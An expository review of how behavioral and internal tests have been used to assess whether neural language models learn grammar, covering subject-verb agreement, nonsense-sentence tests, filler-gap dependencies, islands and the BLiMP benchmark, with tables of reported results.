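# Behavioral tests and internal analysis as evidence of what language models know about grammar

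## What counts as evidence that a language model knows grammar?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from their context. It learns from text alone. Linzen and Baroni explain in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) that its designers build in none of the parse trees or logical formulas that linguists use to describe sentences. Since 2016, researchers have been testing whether such networks still learn the grammar of a language, mostly with methods that psychologists developed for people. They take a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. This is behavioral evidence, which comes only from a model's inputs and outputs. Internal evidence comes from the numbers inside the network, which researchers can read and change.

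Linguists care about the answer because many of them have held that nobody could learn a language without a good deal of inborn structure, and a network that learned grammar from raw text would challenge that view. They disagree about what the tests have found. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) cite some researchers who hold that language models have largely mastered grammar and others who are much more sceptical. They think the disagreement is partly about how to measure grammatical knowledge.

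### From the next word to the whole sentence

At each position in the training text, the network assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the word that did come next more probable in that context. For example, training on "the children went outside to play" raises the probability of "play" after "the children went outside to".

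Next-word probabilities also give a probability for any string of words, because one can multiply them together:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The product is the probability of the string. It gets extremely small for long strings, so researchers often work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. The less expected a word is, the higher its surprisal. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and surprisals are added where probabilities would be multiplied.

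One example is the pair "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| keys | 1/4,096 | 12 bits |
| to | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| the | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| cabinet | 1/512 | 9 bits |
| are | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| is (in place of "are") | 1/64 | 6 bits |

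The first five words contribute 28 bits in either version. The version with "are" totals 32 bits, or about one chance in 4.3 billion, and the version with "is" totals 34 bits, or about one in 17 billion. A model with these numbers "prefers" "are", which means only that it gives "are" four times the probability of "is". Together, the two verbs get only about 8% of the probability after "cabinet", and the rest goes to other words, such as "in" or "were". The evidence about grammar therefore comes from comparing the two probabilities, since the size of either one alone reveals little. If the sentence continues with "on the table", the probabilities of those words are multiplied in too and can widen or narrow the gap.

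### Why the nearest noun is the wrong guide

An English verb in the third-person present changes form with the number of its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". It agrees with the head of the subject, the noun that the rest of the subject phrase depends on. In "the keys to the cabinet", the head is "keys", and "to the cabinet" specifies which keys. "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between the head and the verb that differs from the head in number.

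*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) made subject-verb agreement a standard test for neural networks. It explains why agreement is hard for a model that receives a sentence only as a sequence of words. Any number of words can separate the subject from its verb, as in "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is". A model that looks back over a fixed number of words will miss the subject when the separation is longer than that.

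Attractors are the worse problem. In most English sentences the noun nearest the verb is its subject, so a rule that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would usually work on ordinary text. It would fail on "the ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive is", where three plural nouns follow "ratio". Agreeing with the first noun does not work either. "The toy of the boys" and "The toy that the boys" have the same nouns in the same order, but the next verb is normally singular after the first, agreeing with "toy", and plural after the second, agreeing with "boys". The verb's form depends on how the words group into phrases and clauses, not on a noun's fixed position in the string.

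### Grammatical, acceptable, likely

The warning against confusing probable sentences with grammatical ones is older than neural language models. Noam Chomsky, in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), offered two strings:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but any speaker of English can tell that only the first is grammatical, so "grammatical" cannot mean "meaningful". He argued that a statistical model would reject both for the same reason, since presumably neither had ever occurred in English discourse. Speakers, however, read the first with the intonation of a normal sentence and the second as a list of unrelated words, and they remember the first more easily. He also gave the example of "I saw a fragile whale" and "I saw a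 fragile of". A speaker may never have encountered either, but still knows at once that English allows only the first.

The statistical half of this argument has held up less well than its conclusion. It applies to a model that counts word sequences and gives zero probability to any it has not seen. Neural language models give every string some probability. They also represent words from similar contexts by similar lists of numbers, so "green ideas" can get a higher probability because the network has seen many other adjectives and nouns together. Such a model need not give the two strings equal probability.

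A language model can still assign a lower probability to a grammatical string than to an ungrammatical one. Using GPT-2, a language model from 2019, Hu and colleagues measured the surprisal of the eight strings formed by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". The grammatical "The moons emerge" had higher surprisal, and so lower probability, than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People mostly write about one moon, and a string's probability reflects its subject matter as well as its grammar.

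A third notion is acceptability, which in Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) applies to utterances that are natural and immediately comprehensible. "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up" is clumsy, and most listeners can't follow a subject like "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", but on Chomsky's account both are grammatical. The second is hard to follow because one relative clause sits inside another, which strains human memory. Ungrammatical sentences can also seem acceptable, since English readers and listeners often don't much mind agreement errors.

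This rests on Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. People often make false starts, change plans mid-sentence or misspeak, and such errors do not show that they lack the rule. Grammaticality is a matter of competence, while acceptability is a matter of performance and depends on other things besides grammar. Syntactic Structures (1957) did not discuss cognition, as Lightfoot notes in his introduction to the second edition, but by 1965 Chomsky was describing a grammar as a theory of what is in a speaker's mind.

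Nobody can observe competence directly. Chomsky thought linguists had to infer it from performance and from speakers' reports of their intuitions, and he doubted that anyone would ever find a reliable operational test for grammaticality. Any proposed test would first have to match native speakers' intuitions on the clear cases.

Asking a language model whether a sentence is grammatical may not reveal what it knows about grammar. Hu and colleagues point out that a model trained without the word "grammatical" might be unable to answer, yet know as much about sentence structure as one that can. This is a reason to infer the model's judgment from the probabilities it assigns. Human speakers still set the standard of correctness. Researchers also have to interpret whether a wrong answer shows that the model lacks the knowledge or, like a tired speaker, failed to apply it.

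### Inferring structure from the outside

Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have always relied on behavioral tests because they can seldom intervene in a living brain. They change a sentence and measure how people respond, either by collecting judgments of how good it sounds or by timing readers. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to see each new word, and a delay at a word suggests that the reader had trouble there. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) reports six self-paced reading experiments on how attractors affect readers.

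Psycholinguists also study mistakes, and mistakes in subject-verb agreement have been especially informative. In *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) provoked such mistakes in an experiment. Forty students heard recorded sentence beginnings and had to repeat each one as fast as they could and finish the sentence however they liked. Thirty-two of the beginnings contained a head noun and a second noun. Each of these came in eight versions, which varied whether the two nouns matched in number, whether the second noun was singular or plural, and whether the phrase was short ("the key to the cabinets") or long ("the key to the ornate Victorian cabinets").

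Out of 1,280 responses, 63 contained a verb of the wrong number, and 57 of those came after two nouns that differed in number. Fifty of the 57 followed a singular head and a plural second noun, as in "the key to the cabinets are", and only seven followed the reverse. People therefore rarely make this error after phrases like "the keys to the cabinet", a stock example in work on language models.

Bock and Miller used the pattern to rule out three other explanations. The students weren't mishearing "the label on the bottles" as "the label and the bottles", which would make a plural verb correct. If they had been, "the label on the bottle" should have caused the same confusion, but phrases with two singular nouns produced only two errors, against fifty for phrases like "the label on the bottles". Forgetting the first noun doesn't explain the errors either. Long phrases did tax the students'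 memory, since they garbled the beginnings nearly three times as often, but they made almost the same number of agreement errors after mismatched nouns in long phrases (29) as in short ones (28). Finally, speakers weren't simply taking the second noun for the subject, because a singular second noun would then have misled them as often as a plural one, and it didn't.

A second experiment, with 64 people, tested whether meaning caused the errors. Subjects of English sentences tend to be living things, so a living noun near the verb might make the verb agree with it. The experimenters compared phrases such as "the author of the speeches" and "the speech of the authors". After they corrected for the errors people made even when the nouns matched, the number of errors depended on whether the second noun was plural, but not on whether it was alive. A repetition with 64 new participants gave the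 same result.

One explanation that involved no grammar remained. Speakers might choose the verb form by the order and number of the nouns, usually following the first noun. The third experiment replaced the preposition with "that", as in "The composer that the songs", which makes the second noun the subject of the next verb. If speakers relied on position, verbs would still mostly agree with the first noun. Instead, 93% of the verbs that showed number agreed with the second noun, compared with 4% in the previous experiment. People therefore responded to the difference between "The toy of the boys" and "The toy that the boys" as the grammar of the two phrases predicts.

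In the third experiment, speakers made more errors when the first noun was alive and the second was not, as in "The politician that the flag". Some seem to have made the politician the one doing something in the inner clause. When their completions showed that reversal, the verb had the wrong number 38% of the time, against 14% otherwise, though the 38% is shaky because there were only 13 such completions. A listener would hear the same kind of mistake as in the first experiment, but here the speaker had mixed up the subject, and it took a separate comparison to tell the two causes apart.

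Brehm and colleagues (2022) report that the completion task reliably produces agreement errors in English, Dutch, German, French, Hebrew and Italian.

### Looking inside a network

Bock and Miller could not set a speaker's mental record of the subject to "plural" and observe which verb form the speaker then used. An experimenter can try something close to this with a neural network.

Most of the early studies used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads a sentence from left to right and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers, with learned "gates" that control how much each new word changes it. Most current language models are transformers. At each word, a transformer can draw on what it has computed for all the earlier words instead of on a single running summary. It does this through a mechanism called attention, which learns how much weight to give each earlier word. In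 both designs, the list of numbers that the network computes for a word at a given layer is called a hidden state.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from hidden states. After "The keys to the cabinet", a probe might be used to detect that the subject is plural. In ablation, researchers switch off part of the network and check how its behavior changes, such as whether the preference for "are" disappears. An intervention alters the hidden state while the network is running. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter replaces part of the hidden state for "The keys to the cabinet" with the corresponding part from "The key to the cabinet" and checks whether the preferred verb switches to "is".

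A model's preference for the right sentence doesn't by itself show which rule the model has learned. In the invented example, the model correctly made "are" four times as probable as "is". A network that had learned to find the subject would do this, but so would one that made the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence, or one that chose a plural verb whenever any plural noun had appeared earlier. Ruling out such rules for human speakers took several experiments.

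## How was subject-verb agreement turned into a test of neural networks?

In 2016, Linzen and colleagues used subject-verb agreement to make test questions from a large corpus with little effort. They cut sentences off just before a present-tense verb and had the network guess whether the missing verb was singular or plural. The original sentence gave the answer, so nobody had to work out which noun was the subject. For example, given "The keys to the cabinet", the network should answer "plural".

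They took about 1.35 million of these questions from Wikipedia, trained the network on 9% of them and kept 90% for testing. The test set had to be large because difficult sentences are rare. The network was an LSTM with 50 hidden units, and a simple classifier turned its last hidden state into "singular" or "plural". It received each word as an arbitrary symbol, without its spelling, so it could not use the "-s" on "keys" to tell that the word was plural. But the experimenters replaced rare words, about one in ten, with part-of-speech labels that do mark number.

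### Easy sentences and hard ones

The network got only 0.83% of the test questions wrong. For comparison, Linzen and colleagues trained other LSTMs on only the nouns of each sentence, in their original order. For "The keys to the cabinet", these noun-only baselines received "keys cabinet", without the "to" that shows how the two nouns relate. Their error rate was 4.2% with common nouns alone and 4.5% with pronouns and names included.

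A network can answer about 95% of the questions correctly from only a list of nouns. An experimenter can learn whether a network follows the grammar or such a shortcut only from sentences where the two give different answers.

With no noun between subject and verb, the full network's error rate was 0.4% for singular subjects and 1% for plural ones. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the rates rose to 6.5% and 5.4%. Agreeing with the nearest noun would have been wrong in all of these attractor sentences, and the noun-only baselines were wrong in 40% to 46% of them. In sentences where every noun between subject and verb was an attractor, Linzen and colleagues found that errors rose from about 4% with one attractor to 17.6% with four, where the noun-only error rate reached 84%. When there were no nouns in between, distance had little effect on accuracy for gaps of up to 15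 words.

The network made more errors on sentences with relative clauses. With a single attractor, its error rate was 3.2% when there was no relative clause, 9.9% when there was one that began with a word such as "that", and 25% when this word was omitted, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". It evidently relied heavily on small words that mark where a clause begins. Some of its other mistakes did not involve attractors. It predicted a singular verb after "Conservation refugees", and a plural one after "The ship that the player drives", which has no plural noun, possibly because "drives" can also be a plural noun.

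The LSTM's errors only partly resembled those of humans. Bock and Miller's speakers made errors almost only when a plural noun followed a singular head, while the LSTM showed a much weaker version of this asymmetry, with error rates of 6.5% and 5.4%.

Linzen and colleagues also looked inside the network, on a small scale. They gave it phrases like "The toy of the boys" and "The toy that the boys" and plotted the activations of all 50 units word by word. One unit tracked the number of the first noun through "of the boys", but reset at "that" and then tracked the second noun, which is what the grammar requires. In a longer clause, "The houses that the man from the office across the street", the effect of "that" faded over the following words, and the network predicted the wrong verb form.

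### Training on words alone

The network described so far was trained with the correct answer, singular or plural, for every sentence. Language models are trained without such labels, so Linzen and colleagues repeated the experiment with other training objectives. A network that was also given the singular form of the verb had an error rate of 0.8%. Another was trained to classify whole sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, after the experimenters had changed the verb's number in half of them. Its training labels did not mark where the error was, and its error rate was 2.5%.

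The language model was trained only to predict the next word. The test compared the probabilities the model gave to the two forms of the verb, such as "write" and "writes", and the wrong form got the higher probability 6.78% of the time. That is worse than the noun-only baselines, although those had been trained to predict the verb's number. On sentences with several attractors, the model did worse than chance. A network that knew nothing about agreement would be expected to score at chance, so the attractors were systematically pulling the model's predictions toward the wrong form.

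The small language model may have done poorly because 50 units were too few for predicting one word out of 10,000, a much larger task than choosing between two labels. Linzen and colleagues therefore tested a Google language model with about a billion parameters (adjustable weights), then the state of the art. With one attractor, its error rate was 28.5%, against 32.6% for the small model on the same sentences. With four attractors, it made more errors than always guessing "singular" would have.

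They concluded that an LSTM can learn agreement when trained on it directly, but that learning to predict words does not provide a sufficient signal. They also argued that a network that needs explicit instruction is a doubtful model of how a child learns, because children rarely hear ungrammatical sentences labeled as such. Their conclusion about word prediction rested on two language models, one built by other researchers and one they had trained only once, whereas the number-prediction results were averages over 20 training runs.

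### Nonsense sentences and a reversal

The negative conclusion stood for about two years, until *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018), which Linzen co-wrote, reopened the question. The paper also raised a concern about the positive results. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could correctly choose "bark" without finding the subject, because its training texts mention barking dogs but never barking neighbourhoods.

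"Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically" (2018) tested agreement with nonsense sentences modeled on Chomsky's "colorless green ideas". It replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in real sentences with a random word of the same category and grammatical form, leaving words like "the" and "for" in place. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The correct final verb is still "finds" rather than "find", but the meaning of the sentence no longer helps a network choose between them. The test included nine nonsense versions of each original sentence.

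Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs only to predict the next word, using 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages. To find test sentences, they automatically searched treebanks, collections of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, for constructions in which two words always agree in number. They kept examples with at least three words between the two. In Italian, Hebrew and Russian, the search found much more than subject-verb agreement, including adjectives that agree with nouns.

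The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%. The "five-word LSTM" had access to only five words at a time. The "counting model" used counts of sequences of up to five words in the training text.

| Language | Original sentences in the test | LSTM, originals | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word LSTM, nonsense | Counting model, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 52.8 |
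| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 56.8 |

The counting model did about as well on nonsense sentences as a rule of always picking the more common form, so remembered word sequences can't explain the LSTM's success. But some of that success is less impressive than it looks, because the five-word LSTM came within about three points of the full one in Hebrew and Russian. The two agreeing words were only about four words apart on average, so both often fell inside its window. English was the hardest language and had the least data, with only 41 original sentences. Each sentence therefore counted for more than two percentage points, and some were ambiguous, such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" could be a noun.

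For Italian, Gulordava and colleagues gave the same sentences to native speakers online and asked them to pick the singular or the plural form. People chose correctly 94.5% of the time on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones. They were two to three points more accurate than the LSTM, and their accuracy dropped by about as much as the LSTM's on the nonsense sentences. People and the model also tended to be right on the same sentences. In a nonsense phrase that translates as "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", both made "pedestrian" agree with "rules". This counted as an error because the original structure required agreement with "orchard", but it is a sensible reading.

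The reversal came when Gulordava and colleagues tested their English LSTM on the 2016 sentences, leaving out any that had appeared in its training text. It did far better than Google's model had done and came close to the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained explicitly on verb number. An LSTM could therefore learn agreement from next-word prediction, and the earlier models had just not learned it well. Gulordava and colleagues attributed the difference to careful tuning of the training settings, but could not say which settings mattered. Consistent with this, among the 68 LSTMs they trained for each language, those that predicted ordinary text better also did better on agreement.

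I take from this that a network's failure on an agreement test is evidence of what that network learned, but much weaker evidence of what its design and training objective could have produced. Later researchers haven't always kept this in mind. Gulordava and colleagues were cautious about their positive result, concluding "tentatively" that such networks can build abstract grammatical representations. Other researchers later examined the internal workings of their English network to see how it kept track of grammatical number.

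### Basque

Three of those four languages are Indo-European. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018) argued that a small sample of languages can mislead, and they studied Basque. A Basque verb agrees with its subject, direct object and indirect object. In "Kutxazainek bezeroari liburuak eman dizkiote" ("The cashiers gave the books to the customer"), the last word encodes "they", "them" and "to him or her". Noun endings show who does what, and word order is fairly free. The common ending "-ak" marks either a plural object or the singular subject of a verb that takes an object.

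Ravfogel and colleagues blanked out the verb and trained an LSTM that read the sentence in both directions to predict the number of each of the three participants. Accuracy was 87.1% for the subjects of verbs that take an object and 93.8% for the category that covers objects and the subjects of other verbs. It was 98% for indirect objects, but these are rare, and the network found only 55% of those present. The English network had scored above 99% on ordinary sentences.

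The gap overstates the difficulty of the grammar, because Basque speakers often leave the subject out. In 55% of the sentences whose verb marked a plural subject of this kind, no word carried the matching plural ending, so the network had to guess from context. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore reversed the task by keeping the verb, stripping the endings from the nouns and having the network restore them. It still made many mistakes, and it made more when the verb nearest to a noun was not the noun's own verb. This looks like a version of the nearest-noun shortcut, though they noted that the two sets of sentences also differed in the distance between noun and verb.

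### Sentences built from templates

Searching a corpus for hard test sentences has limits in any language, because such sentences are rare, automatic parsers make the most mistakes on them, and natural sentences differ from each other in many ways at once. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, instead wrote templates from which a program generated about 350,000 minimal pairs. The template for simple agreement, for example, combines "the" with every noun from one list and every verb from another. They kept separate lists for animate and inanimate subjects to avoid sentences such as "the apple laughs."

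The pairs covered two phenomena besides agreement. Reflexive pronouns such as "himself" must match a noun in their own clause. Negative polarity items such as "ever" need, roughly, a negative word in the right structural position, so "No students have ever lived here" is fine and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. These two sentences differ in their first word, but the error appears only at "ever", so comparing the probabilities of two verbs won't work. Marvin and Linzen instead compared the probabilities of the complete sentences.

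They tested an LSTM language model with the same size, settings and training text as the English model of Gulordava and colleagues. A second LSTM also learned to label words with detailed grammatical categories. People recruited online saw both sentences of a pair and picked the more acceptable one. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. In each pair, the wrong form comes after the slash.

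| Example | LSTM | LSTM with grammatical labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author laughs/laugh | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| The bankers knew the officer smiles/smile | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| The farmer near the parents smiles/smile | 57 | 69 | 85 |
| The officers that love the skater smile/smiles | 56 | 74 | 88 |
| The farmer that the parents love swims/swim | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents love/loves swims | 84 | 89 | 78 |
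| The senators embarrassed themselves/herself | 83 | 86 | 96 |
| The manager that the architects like doubted himself/themselves | 55 | 56 | 87 |
| No/Most students have ever lived here | 40 | 48 | 98 |

The LSTM was excellent when subject and verb were adjacent but close to chance when a phrase or clause came between them. This is hard to reconcile with the 81% accuracy that the same kind of model had reached on English corpus sentences. Marvin and Linzen thought their sentences were probably harder than anything in a small treebank. The scoring method may also have contributed. In their word-by-word plots, the LSTM typically favored the correct verb even in relative clauses where its whole-sentence score was poor.

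The LSTM's average scores hide large differences between sentences. For sentences like "The authors that the minister likes laugh", with a plural subject and a singular attractor, it was right only 18% of the time. When both nouns were plural, it was right 50% of the time, even though there was no singular noun to attract the verb. Marvin and Linzen suggest that it defaulted to singular verbs, as young children do. Its accuracy also varied with the verb, which would not happen if it were applying a fully abstract rule. In simple agreement, it was always right with "is" and "are" but right only 60% of the time with "swims".

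Human performance was also an imperfect standard of comparison. People did worse than the LSTM on the verb inside the relative clause ("the parents love/loves"), apparently because they confused the two subjects. The correct subject of that verb is the nearby noun, which helps a model that is mostly sensitive to nearby words.

The pairs with "ever" were the least successful part of the design, as Marvin and Linzen acknowledged. A counting model got 6% of the simple ones right, presumably because "most students" is a more frequent phrase than "no students". The LSTM did give "ever" a lower probability in the ungrammatical sentence, but the difference was too small to offset the higher probability of that sentence's opening words.

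### Agreement scores since then

Large language models have since superseded these LSTMs. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested 42 of them on more than 128,000 agreement pairs from 101 languages, made from real sentences and balanced for attractors and distance. On English, most of the largest models scored between 98.3% and 99.5%. The two best models averaged 90.2% over all languages, and about 80% on those with the least text on the web. Small models trained on a single language beat all the large ones in 14 languages, which suggests that a lack of suitable training text explains much of the remaining error. *Copy First, Translate Later*, a 2026 study of multilingual training, calls the test "fairly simple".

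Jumelet and colleagues found that attractors still narrowed the gap in probability between the right and the wrong sentence, while distance did not, similar to the 2016 results. But models still mostly answer correctly. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the subject and the noun after it always differed in number, yet four of five models chose correctly at least 90% of the time in every condition.

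Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, returned to the concern behind the nonsense sentences, that a model may only know which nouns tend to appear with which verbs. They taught a pair of invented nouns, one for a single creature and one for several, to two models that accept images. The captions were otherwise identical, so only the pictures showed which noun was which. The models then chose the right verbs for the new nouns more often than chance, even with three attractors. They were less accurate than with real nouns, and their accuracy fell as the number of attractors increased.

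Models with high scores still make different errors from people. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports that verbs with the wrong number were more surprising to every model it covers, as they are to readers. But for most of the models, an attractor also made a wrong verb less surprising when the subject was plural, as in "the slogans on the poster was". The human data do not show this effect.

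## How was the method extended to the rest of grammar?

In Marvin and Linzen's test of "ever", the frequency of the opening words obscured the contrast in grammar. Agreement tests mostly avoid this problem because they compare "is" and "are" in the same position in the same sentence. Other rules link a word to something much earlier, or to a position with no word, and two sentences that differ in grammar then usually differ in frequency too. Psycholinguists already used factorial designs to deal with this problem. The experimenter varies two things independently, writes sentences for all four combinations, and checks whether one change alters the effect of the other.

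### Four sentences instead of two

Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) ran such experiments on four language models in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*. They used surprisal in place of reading time, because people generally read a word more slowly the higher its surprisal. Two of the models were large LSTMs, one from Google and the English one by Gulordava and colleagues. The other two, a small LSTM and a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), had learned from only about a million words. An RNNG learns from sentences together with their parse trees and builds a tree as it predicts each word.

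One experiment used words like "as" and "when", which open a subordinate clause and so require a main clause to follow. It had 23 sets of four sentences like these:

- As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office.
- As the doctor studied the textbook.
- The doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office.
- The doctor studied the textbook.

If a model has learned what "as" does, the word should make "the nurse walked into the office" less surprising and a full stop after "textbook" more surprising. All four models passed the first test, but only Gulordava's LSTM and the RNNG passed the second. Google's model had apparently learned that "as" permits a main clause but not that it requires one, which the first test alone would not have shown.

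Futrell and colleagues also used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an analysis that later words rule out. In "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle", readers take the vet for the object of "scratched" and have trouble at "took off". A comma after "scratched" prevents this. All four models had higher surprisal at "took off" when the comma was missing. The effect should shrink if "struggled" replaces "scratched", because "struggled" doesn't take an object, but it shrank only in the two large LSTMs. People find it harder to recover the longer they have held the wrong analysis, but a longer ambiguous stretch weakened the effect in two of the models and made no reliable difference in the other two.

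### A word and an empty position

The same group had already tried the design on a harder case. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", "what" is the thing devoured, so the usual place for an object after "devoured" is empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. To learn this dependency, a network has to generalize about the absence of a word. In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018) tested all four combinations of sentences with or without a filler and with or without a gap. The surprisals in this table are invented, and the underscores mark the gap for the reader only.

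| | Sentence | Grammatical? | Surprisal of "at" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | yes | 4 bits |
| b | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | no | 6 bits |
| c | I know that the lion devoured __ at sunrise | no | 13 bits |
| d | I know what the lion devoured __ at sunrise | yes | 7 bits |

Comparing only b with d, the two sentences with "what", gives the wrong answer: "at" is slightly more surprising in the grammatical sentence, because "devoured" so rarely lacks an object right after it. Comparing c with d gives the right answer, but for a reason that might have nothing to do with gaps. Perhaps "what" makes "at" more probable in any sentence. Wilcox and colleagues therefore calculated an interaction, where S is surprisal:

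(S(b) − S(a)) − (S(d) − S(c))

With the invented numbers, this is (6 − 4) − (7 − 13) = 8 bits. The first bracket measures how much "what" raises surprisal when the object is present, and the second measures how much it lowers surprisal when the object is missing.

The interaction is better evidence than either comparison because general effects cancel. Suppose that "what" adds f bits to the surprisal of "at" in every sentence, that a missing object adds g bits in every sentence, and that the model has learned no connection between them. If the surprisal of "at" is m in sentence a, it is m + f in b, m + g in c, and m + f + g in d. The differences b − a and d − c both equal f, so the interaction is zero. A positive interaction therefore means the effect of "what" depends on whether there is a gap.

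Both large LSTMs showed positive interactions for gaps in subject position, in object position and after a preposition, whereas a model based on counts of five-word sequences scored exactly zero. Adding eight to twelve words between filler and gap hardly weakened the effect. Adding a second gap did weaken it, which is the correct behavior because "what" can normally fill only one gap. For example, "I know what __ devoured __ at sunrise" is ungrammatical.

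*Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) examines sentences with a gap and sentences without one separately, and counts a dependency as learned only if both show the right effect. This is stricter than checking whether the sum of the two effects is positive, because the sum can be positive when only one of them is right.

### Islands

A filler can be any distance from its gap, but some parts of a sentence cannot contain the gap. The linguist John Ross described these parts in 1967 and called them islands. Linguists have often used them to argue for inborn structure, because children seem to learn the restrictions without being taught them. Wilcox and colleagues measured the interaction for gaps inside and outside islands, and took a significant drop inside islands as evidence that a model had learned the restriction.

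| Island | Ungrammatical example | Google's LSTM | Gulordava's LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause with "whether" | I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured __ at the party | learned | partly: the effect also fell in clauses with "that" |
| Adverbial clause | I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed __ on the wrong shelf | learned | learned |
| Clause inside a noun phrase | I know who the family bought the painting that depicted __ last year | learned, with one exception | learned |
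| Phrase inside a subject | I know who the painting by __ fetched a high price at auction | not learned | not learned |

The two models made opposite mistakes with subjects. Google's model accepted a gap in a phrase like "by __" wherever the phrase appeared, while Gulordava's treated the phrase as an island even in an object, where English allows the gap.

A drop in the interaction could also mean that an LSTM simply loses information about earlier words inside a complicated clause. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) reports a control for this. The models' expectations about gender, set up by an earlier word, persisted inside islands, so the models were not losing all earlier information there.

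Wilcox and colleagues read their results as evidence against the idea that learning a language requires a built-in preference for hierarchical structure. They added that the models had learned from far more language than a child hears. They claimed only that the models' predictions linked fillers with gaps, not that the models could sort grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

### BLiMP: 67,000 pairs

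By 2019 many groups were testing grammar, but each used its own measure and only two or three constructions, so their findings were hard to compare. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), covers a wide range of English grammar in a single test. Linguists wrote templates for 67 contrasts, called paradigms, and a program filled each template 1,000 times from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words. The paradigms span twelve areas of grammar. Besides agreement, gaps and islands, they test which verbs take an object ("Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" but not "Rose wasn't boasting Mark") and which adjectives can follow "there was" ("There was bound to be a fish escaping" but not "There was unable to be a fish escaping").

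BLiMP went back to simple pairs and whole-sentence probabilities. To keep the probabilities comparable, the two sentences have equal length, counted in vocabulary entries, and differ in at most one entry. The differing words can still vary in frequency, as "boasting" and "disturbing" do. The program also produces odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argued that this does no harm, because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often yield implausible sentences with little structural variety.

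Because the templates fix in advance which sentence in each pair is correct, Warstadt and colleagues had people check the labels. Twenty native speakers judged five pairs from each paradigm. The majority agreed with the template on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judgments agreed 88.6% of the time. The benchmark leaves out two further paradigms that failed this check. The speakers saw only 335 of the 67,000 pairs, so the check is better evidence about the templates than about any particular sentence.

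The table shows the percentage of correct choices for some of the twelve areas. The LSTM is again Gulordava's English model, and the human figures are for individuals.

| Area | Five-word counting model | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Reflexives ("girls insulted themselves/herself") | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
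| Fillers and gaps | 60.2 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Words like "ever" | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

The LSTM scored below chance on BLiMP's island sentences, although Wilcox and colleagues had found the same network sensitive to several islands. The two results are compatible. Wilcox and colleagues tested whether islands weakened the link between filler and gap, subtracting other influences on probability. BLiMP requires the model to give the whole grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, without correcting for frequency. The two tests also use different island sentences. Whether this LSTM appears to "know" island constraints therefore depends on the test.

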